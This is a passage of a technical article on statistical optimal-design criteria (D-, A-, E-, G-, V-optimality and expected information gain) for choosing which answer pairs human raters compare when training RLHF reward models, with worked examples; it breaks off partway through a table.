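# Which optimal design criteria should choose the comparisons human raters see

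## Reward models, paired comparisons and what one answer can tell

A reward model scores an AI system's answers, and developers fit it so that the answers people prefer score higher. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, the reward model learns scores from many such choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. There are always far more possible pairs than anyone can pay to have judged, so someone has to choose which pairs the raters see. Statisticians have studied such choices for decades as optimal experimental design.

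Choosing which comparisons to show raters has been a problem since the start of modern RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the game score or any other written reward. Instead, people watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. To choose the clips, the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons collected so far. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, predicted the winner of each pair with every predictor, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most, reasoning that the data had not yet settled which clip was better in those pairs.

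"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" calls its rule of choosing pairs where the model is unsure a "crude approximation" and reports that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Ideally, it says, one would choose queries by the expected value of information, meaning how much better one could expect to act after hearing the answer, but it leaves that to future work. The evidence that the rule can impair performance comes from an ablation in which the system picked pairs uniformly at random instead. The ablation used 700 labels and five runs for each robotics task, and 5,500 labels and, with minor exceptions, three runs for each Atari game. A program supplied the labels by naming whichever clip had the higher true reward. Three to five runs with a rater that never errs can't settle how well the rule would work with people, but they do suggest that choosing pairs where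 the model is unsure isn't always better than choosing them at random.

Another of their ablations makes the choice of comparisons look more important. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, because the early comparisons did not cover the agent's later behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys.

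### Why the choice of pairs matters

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Preference data for language models costs far more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says a smaller contract, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, costs about $500,000, and warns buyers to expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Raters also need much longer to compare two long answers about a legal question or a piece of code than the three to five seconds they needed for a pair of video clips.

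Each comparison gives buyers little information for their money. The field relies on comparisons because people can judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good one, but a choice between two options carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If the developers are 98% sure which answer will win, the result gives them about 0.14 bits on average. Some interfaces collect more detail. Early work at Anthropic had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers still reduced the marks to a binary signal when they trained the reward model, and in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* he describes this reduction as near-universal practice.

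So the annotation budget buys a limited number of bits, and the choice of pairs determines what those bits are about. Stanford's online course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* puts the possible saving from well-chosen comparisons at 80% of annotation cost, but cites no experiment for the figure. Only experiments can show whether savings close to that size occur when people train language models.

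### From choices to scores

Nearly all of this work rests on one assumption about how raters choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers the first answer to the second depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Raters in this model make more mistakes when the answers are close in score. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Practitioners sometimes adjust the model. For example, Christiano and colleagues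 assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

The scores have to come from somewhere. In the simplest useful case an answer has a list of measurable features φ, and its score is a weighted sum of them, r = θ·φ, with one unknown weight in θ for each feature. The score gap between two answers is then z·θ, where the feature difference z = φ₁ − φ₂ records how the first answer differs from the second. The model becomes

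p = σ(z·θ).

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. People who collect preferences can therefore use the existing theory of experimental design for logistic regression.

The linear form describes the last layer of a typical reward model. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. If they hold the rest of the network fixed, the inputs to the last layer are the features and the weights of that layer are θ. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. In practice developers train the whole network, so the features change as labels come in and the linear theory holds only approximately.

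Fitting means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Write y = 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and y = 0 otherwise. If the raters answer independently given θ, the log-likelihood of n comparisons is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ], with pᵢ = σ(zᵢ·θ).

No formula gives the maximum directly, but the function is concave, so a computer climbing uphill cannot get stuck on a lesser peak.

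### The information in one comparison

The more sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, the more precisely the data determine θ, because fewer values of θ fit almost as well as the best one. Fisher information measures this curvature. Stanford's course defines it as the expected value of minus the second derivative of the log-probability of the observation. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator of θ can have a variance below the inverse of the Fisher information.

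For one comparison the derivation takes three steps. The logistic function has the convenient derivative σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). Differentiating y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) once with respect to θ therefore gives

(y − p) z,

which is the rater's deviation from the forecast, multiplied by the way in which the answers differ. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p) zzᵀ. Changing the sign leaves the Fisher information of one comparison:

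I(θ) = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

Here zzᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the j-th and k-th entries of z. The rater's answer y no longer appears in the formula, so developers can calculate how informative a comparison will be before anyone answers it. All of optimal design for comparisons depends on this. But p still depends on θ, which developers are trying to learn, so in practice they have to use their current best guess of θ.

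The first factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of the rater's answer. It peaks at 0.25 when the odds are even and falls to about 0.02 when one response wins 98% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to chess, where we learn little about either player's strength from a game between a world champion and a beginner.

The second factor, zzᵀ, depends on which features differ between the answers and by how much. A pair of answers that differ only in length gives information only about the weight on length. Each comparison gives information about the weights only along the direction of z, however many features there are. A reward model with 4,096 features therefore needs at least 4,096 comparisons in independent directions before every weight can be estimated from the data alone. Doubling the difference between the answers multiplies zzᵀ by four.

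Increasing one factor tends to reduce the other, because answers that differ more in a feature that matters are also easier to tell apart. Take a single feature with a true weight of 1. A pair that differs by 1 in that feature yields information of 0.20, a pair that differs by 2.4 yields 0.44, and a pair that differs by 5 yields only 0.17. Raters would decide the most informative of these pairs the same way eleven times out of twelve. Even odds maximise only the first factor, so the rule "ask about toss-ups" is wrong in general, even when every assumption of the model holds. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good dataset covers a wide range of feature differences and keeps the reward differences moderate.

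Toss-ups also call for caution because the rater may not have noticed the relevant difference between the two responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model by an attention factor β, which is small when that difference is hard to notice. If β is zero and the rater has no default leaning, the rater's answer is a fair coin flip, which has the maximum entropy of one bit but carries no information about reward. One bit is therefore only an upper limit on what an answer can tell, and many answers tell much less. More generally, the Fisher information about the reward gap is β²p(1 − p), which never exceeds β²/4, so halving β cuts this bound to a quarter of its value.

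### Beliefs, pools and batches

Developers usually have earlier data, or at least some idea of which weights are plausible, which they express as a prior distribution over θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the raters' answers to give the posterior, which describes the updated beliefs. This posterior then serves as the prior for the next round. The prior is usually a normal distribution, whose mean is the best guess of θ and whose covariance matrix V₀ describes the uncertainty.

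A normal prior combined with logistic answers does not give an exactly normal posterior. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of the textbook that accompanies the course, works through the standard remedy, the Laplace approximation: find the peak of the posterior and fit a normal distribution whose curvature matches there. The new covariance V then satisfies

V⁻¹ ≈ V₀⁻¹ + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

In this formula, each comparison adds its Fisher information to the existing precision, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The approximation is reasonable because the posterior in this model has a single peak, although the true posterior can be noticeably lopsided after only a few labels.

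The candidate pool is the set of unlabelled pairs that developers can choose from. It grows quickly, since 1,000 prompts with eight answers each give 28,000 pairs within prompts. It also limits any selection rule, because raters can't compare answers that nobody has generated. Lambert stresses that the answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers need to refresh the pool as the model changes.

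Developers send raters a batch, a group of pairs from the pool to label before the next refit. In the loop that Shen and colleagues describe, the current model scores possible batches, raters label the one with the highest score, and developers retrain the model on all the data collected so far, then repeat the process. Batches are necessary when many raters work in parallel and vendors deliver weekly, but they make it harder to choose pairs. Two near-duplicate pairs may each look excellent alone, but the second adds much less once the first is in the batch. Checking every combination is impractical because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten pairs from a thousand.

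A selection criterion is the quantity that developers maximise when they choose the next pair or batch. Some criteria summarise the precision matrix as a single number, such as its determinant in D-optimality. Others, such as expected information gain, measure how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ. The baseline for all of them is random selection, which draws pairs uniformly from the pool and ignores the model. Random selection is a good baseline because it takes almost no compute, isn't affected by the model's errors, and on average preserves the mix of pairs in the pool.

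### A running example

A small example shows how the criteria differ. Suppose that answers have three features: correctness, formality of tone, and use of bullet points. The developers' current beliefs about the three weights are independent normal distributions with means (2, 0, 0) and variances (0.25, 1, 0.01), or standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 0.1. They are confident that raters reward correctness and know roughly how strongly. They have no idea whether raters like a formal tone, but they are confident that raters hardly care about bullet points either way.

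The pool contains four pairs of answers. In pair A, the answers are nearly identical, but the first is very slightly more correct. In pair B, the first answer is clearly more correct. The answers in pair C differ only in tone, and those in pair D differ only in their use of bullet points.

| Pair | Feature difference z | Score gap z·θ: mean (standard deviation) | Chance that the first answer wins, at the mean | The same chance, two standard deviations either side |
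|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near-copy | (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.1 (0.025) | 52% | 51% to 54% |
| B, predicted clear win | (1, 0, 0) | 2 (0.5) | 88% | 73% to 95% |
| C, unknown taste | (0, 1, 0) | 0 (1) | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| D, known indifference | (0, 0, 1) | 0 (0.1) | 50% | 45% to 55% |

The model forecasts exactly even odds for both C and D, so a rule that uses only the forecast cannot distinguish them. For D, the developers have good grounds to believe that raters are almost indifferent. That makes D a near tie, a comparison whose answers have almost equal true reward. A is also a near tie, but its answers are almost identical, while D's look plainly different. For C, the even forecast reflects ignorance. If the developers' beliefs are sound, there is an 84% chance that the true score gap in C is wider than 0.2, the edge of the range given for D, but they do not know which answer scores higher.

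## Criteria for estimating the reward: D-, A-, E-, G- and V-optimality

When raters answer independently, the information from their comparisons adds up. After n comparisons the total Fisher information is the matrix

M = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

With enough answers, the inverse M⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, and zᵀM⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted score gap for a pair with feature difference z. Developers want all of these variances to be small, but labels used on pairs that differ in tone are not available for pairs that differ in correctness. To rank sets of comparisons, developers have to reduce M to a single number. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the letter names of the main criteria for doing this to the statistician Jack Kiefer, who introduced them in 1958.

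### What each criterion minimises

Given the data, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of M, and the half-length of each axis is inversely proportional to the square root of the matching eigenvalue. The ellipsoid is therefore narrow in directions that the comparisons have tested well and long in directions they have hardly tested.

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Geometric meaning |
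|---|---|---|
| D | determinant of M⁻¹ | volume of the ellipsoid |
| A | trace of M⁻¹ | diagonal of a box that just encloses the ellipsoid |
| E | largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | longest axis |
| G | largest zᵀM⁻¹z over the pool | widest range of plausible score gaps for any pair |
| V | average zᵀM⁻¹z over a set of pairs | mean squared width of those ranges |

D-optimality reduces overall imprecision and counts changes in proportion, so halving the variance of a well-known weight is worth as much as halving that of a poorly known one. This can leave a long, thin confidence ellipsoid. Suppose a lopsided design gives two weights variances of 4 and 0.01, while an even design gives them 0.3 each. The lopsided design is better under D-optimality because its determinant is 0.04, against 0.09 for the even design. The even design is better under A-optimality, which minimises the average variance of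 the weights, because its average is 0.3 against 2.0. Huan and colleagues caution that minimising the trace of M⁻¹ is not the same as maximising the trace of M. Developers could maximise the trace of M by repeatedly asking about one kind of pair, but they would learn nothing about the other weights.

E-optimality avoids leaving any combination of weights almost unknown. If the longer answers in a pool are nearly always the more formal ones, raters' choices will give a good estimate of the sum of the weights on length and formality but a very poor estimate of their difference. An E-optimal design puts many labels on the few pairs that separate the two features.

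A poorly estimated combination of weights does no harm if the reward model never has to judge a pair that depends on it. G- and V-optimality therefore minimize the variance of predicted score gaps instead of the variance of the weights. G-optimality minimizes the largest variance among the pairs of interest, and V-optimality minimizes the average. The V criterion equals the trace of M⁻¹L, where L is the average of zzᵀ over those pairs, and replacing L with the identity matrix gives A-optimality. To use V-optimality, developers have to decide which prompts and answers the reward model will later score, and the quality of the design depends on that decision.

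### Why D- and G-optimality coincide

In 1960 Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that minimising the volume of the ellipsoid and minimising the worst prediction variance lead to the same design, under conditions that preference data only partly meet. Their theorem treats a design as a set of shares: each pair z in the pool receives a share λ_z of the labels, and the shares add up to one. It also assumes that every observation has the same noise variance, so the information per observation is M(λ) = Σ λ_z zzᵀ, in units of that noise. If the pool covers all d features, three statements about a design are equivalent:

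- It maximises det M(λ).
- It minimises the largest zᵀM(λ)⁻¹z in the pool.
- That largest value equals d.

The average of zᵀM⁻¹z over the pool, weighted by the shares, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d for every design. The maximum is at least the average, so no design can bring it below d. Moving a little of the budget towards a pair z changes log det M at the rate zᵀM⁻¹z − d. Under a D-optimal design no such move increases log det M, so zᵀM⁻¹z is at most d for every pair, and the maximum is exactly d. The worst prediction variance after n observations with noise variance s² is then s²d/n. Some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs, however large the pool.

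The theorem also shows when careful selection reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs, of which 980 differ only in correctness, ten only in tone and ten only in bullet points, each by one unit. Random selection gives tone 1% of the labels, and its worst prediction variance is 100, compared with 3 for the D-optimal design. It therefore needs about 33 times as many labels for the same worst-case precision. In a pool that covers the features evenly, random selection is close to optimal.

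Real data collection departs from the theorem in two ways. A vendor can't label a pair 1.7 times, so developers have to round the shares. The variance of a rater's choice, p(1 − p), also differs from pair to pair. Multiplying each z by √(p(1 − p)) restores the theorem, but the D-optimal design then minimises the largest value of p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z rather than the largest variance of the score gap.

In the running example, suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 0) and the developers have no prior. The D-optimal design gives a third of the labels to each of pairs B, C and D and none to the near-copy A. Raters' choices on pair B are fairly predictable and so carry less information, which leaves its score gap with a variance of 28.6 per label. The design that minimises the worst score-gap variance gives B 54% of the labels and C and D 23% each, which lowers that variance to 17.5. The A-optimal shares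 are in between, at 44% for B and 28% each for C and D.

### Adding a prior and choosing one pair at a time

Those shares waste labels on pair D, because the developers already know that raters hardly care about bullet points. The Bayesian versions of the criteria take such knowledge into account by replacing M⁻¹ with the posterior covariance. Bayesian D-optimality maximises

log det(M + V₀⁻¹),

where V₀⁻¹ is the precision of the prior. As Huan and colleagues point out, M then no longer has to be invertible, so the criterion still works when there are fewer comparisons than features.

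Since checking every possible batch is impractical, developers usually add one pair at a time. Let V be the current covariance (many papers write Σ) and w = p(1 − p). A comparison changes the precision from V⁻¹ to V⁻¹ + w zzᵀ, and a standard identity, the matrix determinant lemma, gives

det(V⁻¹ + w zzᵀ) = det(V⁻¹) · (1 + w zᵀVz).

The gain from the comparison is therefore

log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀVz).

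It multiplies the variance of the rater's answer by the current variance of the score gap. A pair scores well only if both are sizeable. The corresponding gain for A-optimality, which Stanford's course derives in the same way, is the fall in the total variance of the weights:

w zᵀV²z / (1 + w zᵀVz).

Neither formula requires computing a determinant. After each choice, the developers apply a simple correction to V, which automatically lowers the value of near-duplicates. If a batch contains two copies of pair C, the first adds 0.22 and the second 0.18. Because the gain from adding a given pair can only shrink as the batch grows, a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher guarantees that this greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the largest possible gain, as long as the values of p stay fixed while the developers assemble the batch.

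The scores below are for the running example, with p at the mean of the developers' beliefs. Before any label, the average variance of the three weights is 0.42.

| Pair | p(1 − p) | Variance of the score gap, zᵀVz | D gain | Fall in average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, near-copy | 0.249 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| B, predicted clear win | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| C, unknown taste | 0.25 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.067 |
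| D, known indifference | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000008 |

Pair C ranks first on both measures. It is also the choice under E- and G-optimality, because tone has the most uncertain weight and C has the most uncertain score gap. The forecast is even for both C and D, but C scores about 90 times as high as D because the developers know much less about tone. Pair B ranks second, although its winner is fairly predictable. Its gain is about ten times that of pair D because the size of the weight on correctness is still uncertain.

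The order of pairs A and D reverses between the last two columns. A label on pair D reduces the variance of the weight it measures by 0.25%, while a label on pair A reduces the variance of the correctness weight by 0.016%, so pair D has the higher D gain. But the variance of the correctness weight is 25 times as large, so pair A gives the larger absolute reduction.

The criteria differ more as labels come in. Suppose the pool holds many pairs like C and raters split evenly on them, so the estimated weight on tone stays at zero. Greedy selection by D gain then chooses pairs that test tone for 35 labels before it switches to correctness, while selection by A gain switches after 21. Under E-optimality, only pairs like C are useful until the twelfth label, when tone and correctness become equally uncertain. A one-step E rule then stalls, because no single comparison can shorten two equally long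 axes at once.

The choice of pair under A- and E-optimality also depends on the features' units. If the developers recorded tone on a scale with numbers ten times as large, its weight would be a tenth as large and the variance of that weight would fall from 1 to 0.01. Pair B would then beat C under both criteria, even though the raters and the answers were the same. The D gains would not change. Huan and colleagues count this invariance to rescaling as a distinguishing feature of D-optimality, and it is a strong argument for D when the features are coordinates inside a neural network, whose scale has no natural meaning. G- and V-optimality share this advantage because score gaps don't depend on the units either.

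The table uses p evaluated at a single guess of the weights. In 1995, Kathryn Chaloner and Isabella Verdinelli proposed averaging log det(M + V₀⁻¹) over the prior instead. Averaging lowers C's gain from 0.22 to 0.19 and raises B's to 0.027, but does not change the ranking. Huan and colleagues regard even the averaged version as an approximation, because the posterior after a particular set of answers can differ a good deal from the one the formula implies.

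The developers believe pair B's score gap is between 1 and 3, so they already know which answer raters will usually choose, and a more precise estimate of the gap will not change that. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) raise the more basic objection that D- and G-optimality depend only on the width of such intervals and ignore whether an interval includes zero. This objection is strong if the reward model only has to identify the better answer, but weaker if training uses the size of the score, as reinforcement learning does.

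### Features from a frozen network

A language model's answers don't come with ready-made features, so developers usually treat everything below the final layer as fixed and use the inputs to that layer as φ. This is called the last-layer approximation. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries, which a computer handles easily, whereas a matrix for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

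Stanford's course also describes a version that accounts for weights deeper in the network. It treats the score as a linear function of the weights near their current values and replaces z with the difference between the two answers' gradients, which measure how each score would respond to a small change in each weight. The gain formula keeps the same form, but the vectors become much longer unless developers restrict the gradients to some of the weights.

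The last-layer approximation is reasonable if the network already represents what raters care about. If the network maps two answers to almost the same vector, z is close to zero and so is the pair's score, even when training on such pairs would teach the network to tell the answers apart. A D-optimal rule would then keep skipping the comparisons that could correct the features. *ActiveDPO*, which proposes a selection method for language models, calls earlier methods' assumption of a linear reward function restrictive. Liu and colleagues also note that design-based methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

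The number of features also makes the prior important. With 2,000 labels, at least 2,096 of the 4,096 independent directions receive no information, so the prior alone determines how uncertain the model appears in those directions. Many implementations use a small multiple of the identity matrix for the prior, mainly to keep the calculation stable, and few developers would say it describes what they believe.

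### Designs that leave out p(1 − p)

Several methods avoid having to guess p in advance by dropping the factor p(1 − p) and maximising

det(Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ).

This would be exactly right if raters reported the score gap itself, with noise of constant size. Because the matrix depends only on the features, developers can choose an entire dataset before anyone answers a question and send it to a vendor as a single order.

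In *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to raters who judge a whole list of answers at once. They describe each list by a matrix Aᵢ. When raters rank the answers, the columns of Aᵢ are the feature differences between pairs of answers, so a list of two answers is an ordinary comparison. They extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to these matrices, showing that the shares πᵢ that maximise det(Σ πᵢAᵢAᵢᵀ) also minimise the largest total prediction variance of any list, and that the minimum is again d. Their algorithm, Dope, computes the shares once, draws lists at random in those proportions and fits the weights by maximum likelihood.

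The analysis assumes a linear reward and allows the same list to be shown to raters repeatedly. When raters give each answer a noisy numerical score, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest total squared prediction error on any list shrinks in proportion to d²/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. They report similar results for rankings, which they model with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. A smaller prediction error limits how many answers the fitted model can put in the wrong order.

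Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, aim to minimize simple regret. The fitted reward model picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and the regret is the true reward lost by that pick compared with the best available answer, on the prompt where the loss is largest. Their method, ODPO, takes several answers to each prompt, computes approximately D-optimal shares over all the within-prompt differences, and collects ratings for each comparison in proportion to its share. They assume that the reward is linear in known embeddings, and that every embedding and the true weight vector have length at most 1. After T comparisons, with T at least d², the regret is at most of order d/√T up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no selection method can beat that order in the worst case.

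The guarantee holds only if the pool of prompts and answers is fixed in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if they instead arrive one set at a time, in the worst possible order, the regret of any method can stay above a constant however many labels it collects, because the answers may rarely differ in the features that matter.

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) want to learn one user's taste in images by showing sets of K pictures and asking for the best. Each picture comes from a prompt that a program builds phrase by phrase, so the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length and is too large to list. Schacht and colleagues therefore choose how often K prompt-writing programs should use each phrase at each position, rather than choosing among finished prompts. This turns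 the search into a convex problem of manageable size for A-, V- and D-optimality.

The Cramér–Rao bound is only a lower bound on error, but Schacht and colleagues also prove an upper bound for the regularised estimate they use. Its mean squared error matrix is at most C times the inverse of the regularised information, where C = (1 − r)⁻⁴ and r, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the estimate can stray. At r = 0.5, C is 16. This guarantee uses the true Fisher information, but to compute a design before any answers arrive, they replace each choice probability with 1/K. For pairs, this sets p(1 − p) to 1/4 everywhere, which amounts to dropping it.

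They justify the step by averaging over a prior that favors neither side, under which the mean of p for a pair is one half. But the mean of p(1 − p) is lower than one quarter, its value when p is one half. It is 0.21 for pair C and about 0.09 for a pair whose score gap has a standard deviation of 4. The shortcut therefore overrates pairs with potentially large score gaps. In their experiments with synthetic users and with GPT-4.1-mini acting as a user, the method still needed fewer queries than random selection.

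Leaving out p(1 − p) makes pairs with large feature differences look more informative than they are. In the earlier example of a single feature with a true weight of 1, pairs that differ by 1, 2.4 and 5 carry information of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.17, but the unweighted rule scores them 1, 5.76 and 25. It therefore picks the last pair, whose winner is almost certain, and developers would need about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same precision as with the middle pair. In the running example, both rules rank the four pairs in the same order at first, but the unweighted rule rates B as highly as C after only three labels on pairs like C, while the weighted rule takes about 35.

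How much this matters depends on how wide the score gaps in the pool are. Scheid and colleagues assume that all vectors have length at most 1, so no gap exceeds 2, p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and the distortion is at most a factor of 2.4. The factor rises to 14 if gaps reach 4 and to about 750 if they reach 8. Theorists often summarize the problem with a constant κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)).

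Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, select comparisons of an agent's behaviour with the unweighted matrix and accept a factor of √κ in their guarantees. They give two reasons. First, a new comparison adds one simple term to the unweighted matrix, whereas a new estimate of θ changes every weight in the Fisher information. Second, although the weighted matrix removes √κ from the confidence region, in earlier work the factor reappeared in the final regret bound. This reasoning is sound for worst-case bounds, but those bounds do not measure how many labels the weights save on an ordinary pool.

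### Keeping p(1 − p) and updating it

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the factor and test what it is worth. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. It treats β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the original model as the answer's reward. Kveton and colleagues assume that only the last layer changes, so that the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(φ·θ). The Fisher information then takes the familiar form

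β² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

with the original model entering only through p.

Their algorithm, ADPO, alternates between refitting θ and collecting a label for the pair with the largest D gain. To save computation, the researchers refit only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on labels, and at each step they search a random sample of 256 remaining pairs. A companion algorithm, ADPO+, selects a subset of data that is already labeled, so it saves training time but not annotation. It uses the labels from the full dataset to estimate p.

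Kveton and colleagues prove that, for both algorithms, the largest error in any predicted log-odds shrinks in proportion to d/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Besides the last-layer assumption, the proof requires that features and weights are bounded and that answers are independent given the earlier data. Because each pair can receive only one label, it also requires a pool diverse enough that the best remaining pair is always nearly as informative as the best pair already used. The researchers have no upper bound on how far a real pool falls short of this requirement.

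The error bounds of Kveton and colleagues and of Scheid and colleagues both shrink as d divided by the square root of the number of labels, where d is the number of features, so they shrink very slowly when there are thousands of features. For 4,096 features, the theorem of Scheid and colleagues applies only from about 17 million comparisons. Even then the bound is uninformative, because vectors of length 1 cannot produce a regret above 2, and the explicit bound falls below 2 only after roughly 70 billion comparisons. Such results show how error scales in the worst case, but not whether 5,000 well-chosen labels will beat 5,000 random ones.

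Kveton and colleagues tested the criteria more directly, in experiments on artificial preference data. They built the data from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 384 features and 65,536 pairs, and used a logistic model to make the choices, so the theory's assumptions about raters held. They compared their algorithms with random selection and with APO, an earlier D-optimal rule that leaves out p(1 − p). On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the largest log-odds error of random selection at 32,768, and fewer than 16,384 to match that of APO. These figures overstate the advantage of the weighted criterion, because ADPO+ estimated p from all 65,536 labels. ADPO is a fairer test because it uses only the labels for the pairs it selects. It came second on largest log-odds error, and at larger sample sizes it beat random selection and APO on every measure.

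The advantage was less clear with language models. Kveton and colleagues took 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, from the preference dataset Nectar and trained Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on selected subsets. ADPO+ did best on the two measures of how confidently the model separated good answers from bad. ADPO was among the best three of the five methods at larger sample sizes. Accuracy, the share of pairs the model ordered correctly, showed the least clear trend. The researchers suspect that many answers were similar in quality, so small changes in the model could reverse their order.

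## Expected information gain and the shortcuts used in its place

D-optimality rates a comparison by how far it should shrink an ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid only approximates what developers will believe once the rater has answered. Expected information gain works with the beliefs themselves, whatever their shape. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed it, using the entropy that Claude Shannon had defined for communication. The entropy H(θ) is the average of −log p(θ). It is large when beliefs are spread over many values of θ and small when they are concentrated on a few. The expected information gain of a comparison with feature difference z is the average fall in entropy:

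EIG(z) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y)].

Here y is the rater's answer, and the average weights each of the two possible answers by its probability under current beliefs. A surprising answer can leave developers less certain, but Huan and colleagues note that the average gain is never negative and is zero only when the answer is independent of θ. The gain is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

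Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. But why measure knowledge by entropy, when the variance used in A-optimality would also do? Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, answered by treating the report of one's beliefs as a decision in its own right. A scientist must state a probability distribution q for θ, and receives a utility u that depends on q and on the true θ. Bernardo asks two things of u. It must be proper, so that the scientist does best on average by reporting what she really believes. It must also be local, which means that only the density q gives to the true θ counts. For smooth utilities, these conditions leave only

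u = A log q(θ) + B(θ),

with a positive constant A and any function B. An honest reporter then expects −A·H(θ) plus a term in B that has the same average before and after the experiment. The expected benefit of an experiment is therefore A times its expected information gain.

Properness is hard to object to, but locality is easier to doubt, as a later commentary, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, admits. Suppose two reports give the true weight on correctness the same density, but one puts the rest of its probability on slightly different weights and the other on weights of the opposite sign. A local utility scores them the same, although the second report would more often lead to a reward model that prefers wrong answers. Bernardo offered the argument for scientists who can't say in advance what their results will be worth. Developers who know how they will use a reward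 model are better able to judge that.

### The model's uncertainty minus the rater's

Computing the gain from its definition takes a fresh posterior for every candidate pair and each of its two answers, or 56,000 posteriors for a pool of 28,000 pairs. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. Since p(θ | y)/p(θ) = p(y | θ)/p(y), the average logarithm of the left side, which is the information gain, equals the average logarithm of the right side:

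EIG(z) = H(y) − E_θ[H(y | θ)].

For a choice between two answers this becomes

EIG(z) = h(p̄) − E_θ[h(σ(z·θ))],

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome and p̄ is the average of σ(z·θ) over current beliefs.

The first term is the model's uncertainty about what the rater will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known exactly, so it measures the rater's own inconsistency. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) named the criterion BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and extended it to preferences. The gain is large when different plausible weights give confident but conflicting predictions. To estimate it, developers draw perhaps a hundred weight vectors from the posterior, compute the choice probability under each, and subtract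 the average of the entropies of these probabilities from the entropy of their average. They can reuse the same draws for every pair in the pool.

The table below lists the two terms and their difference for the running example, in bits. The last column is half the D gain, converted to bits.

| Pair | Model's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain | Half the D gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
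| A, near-copy | 0.9982 | 0.9981 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| B, predicted clear win | 0.5547 | 0.5353 | 0.0194 | 0.0187 |
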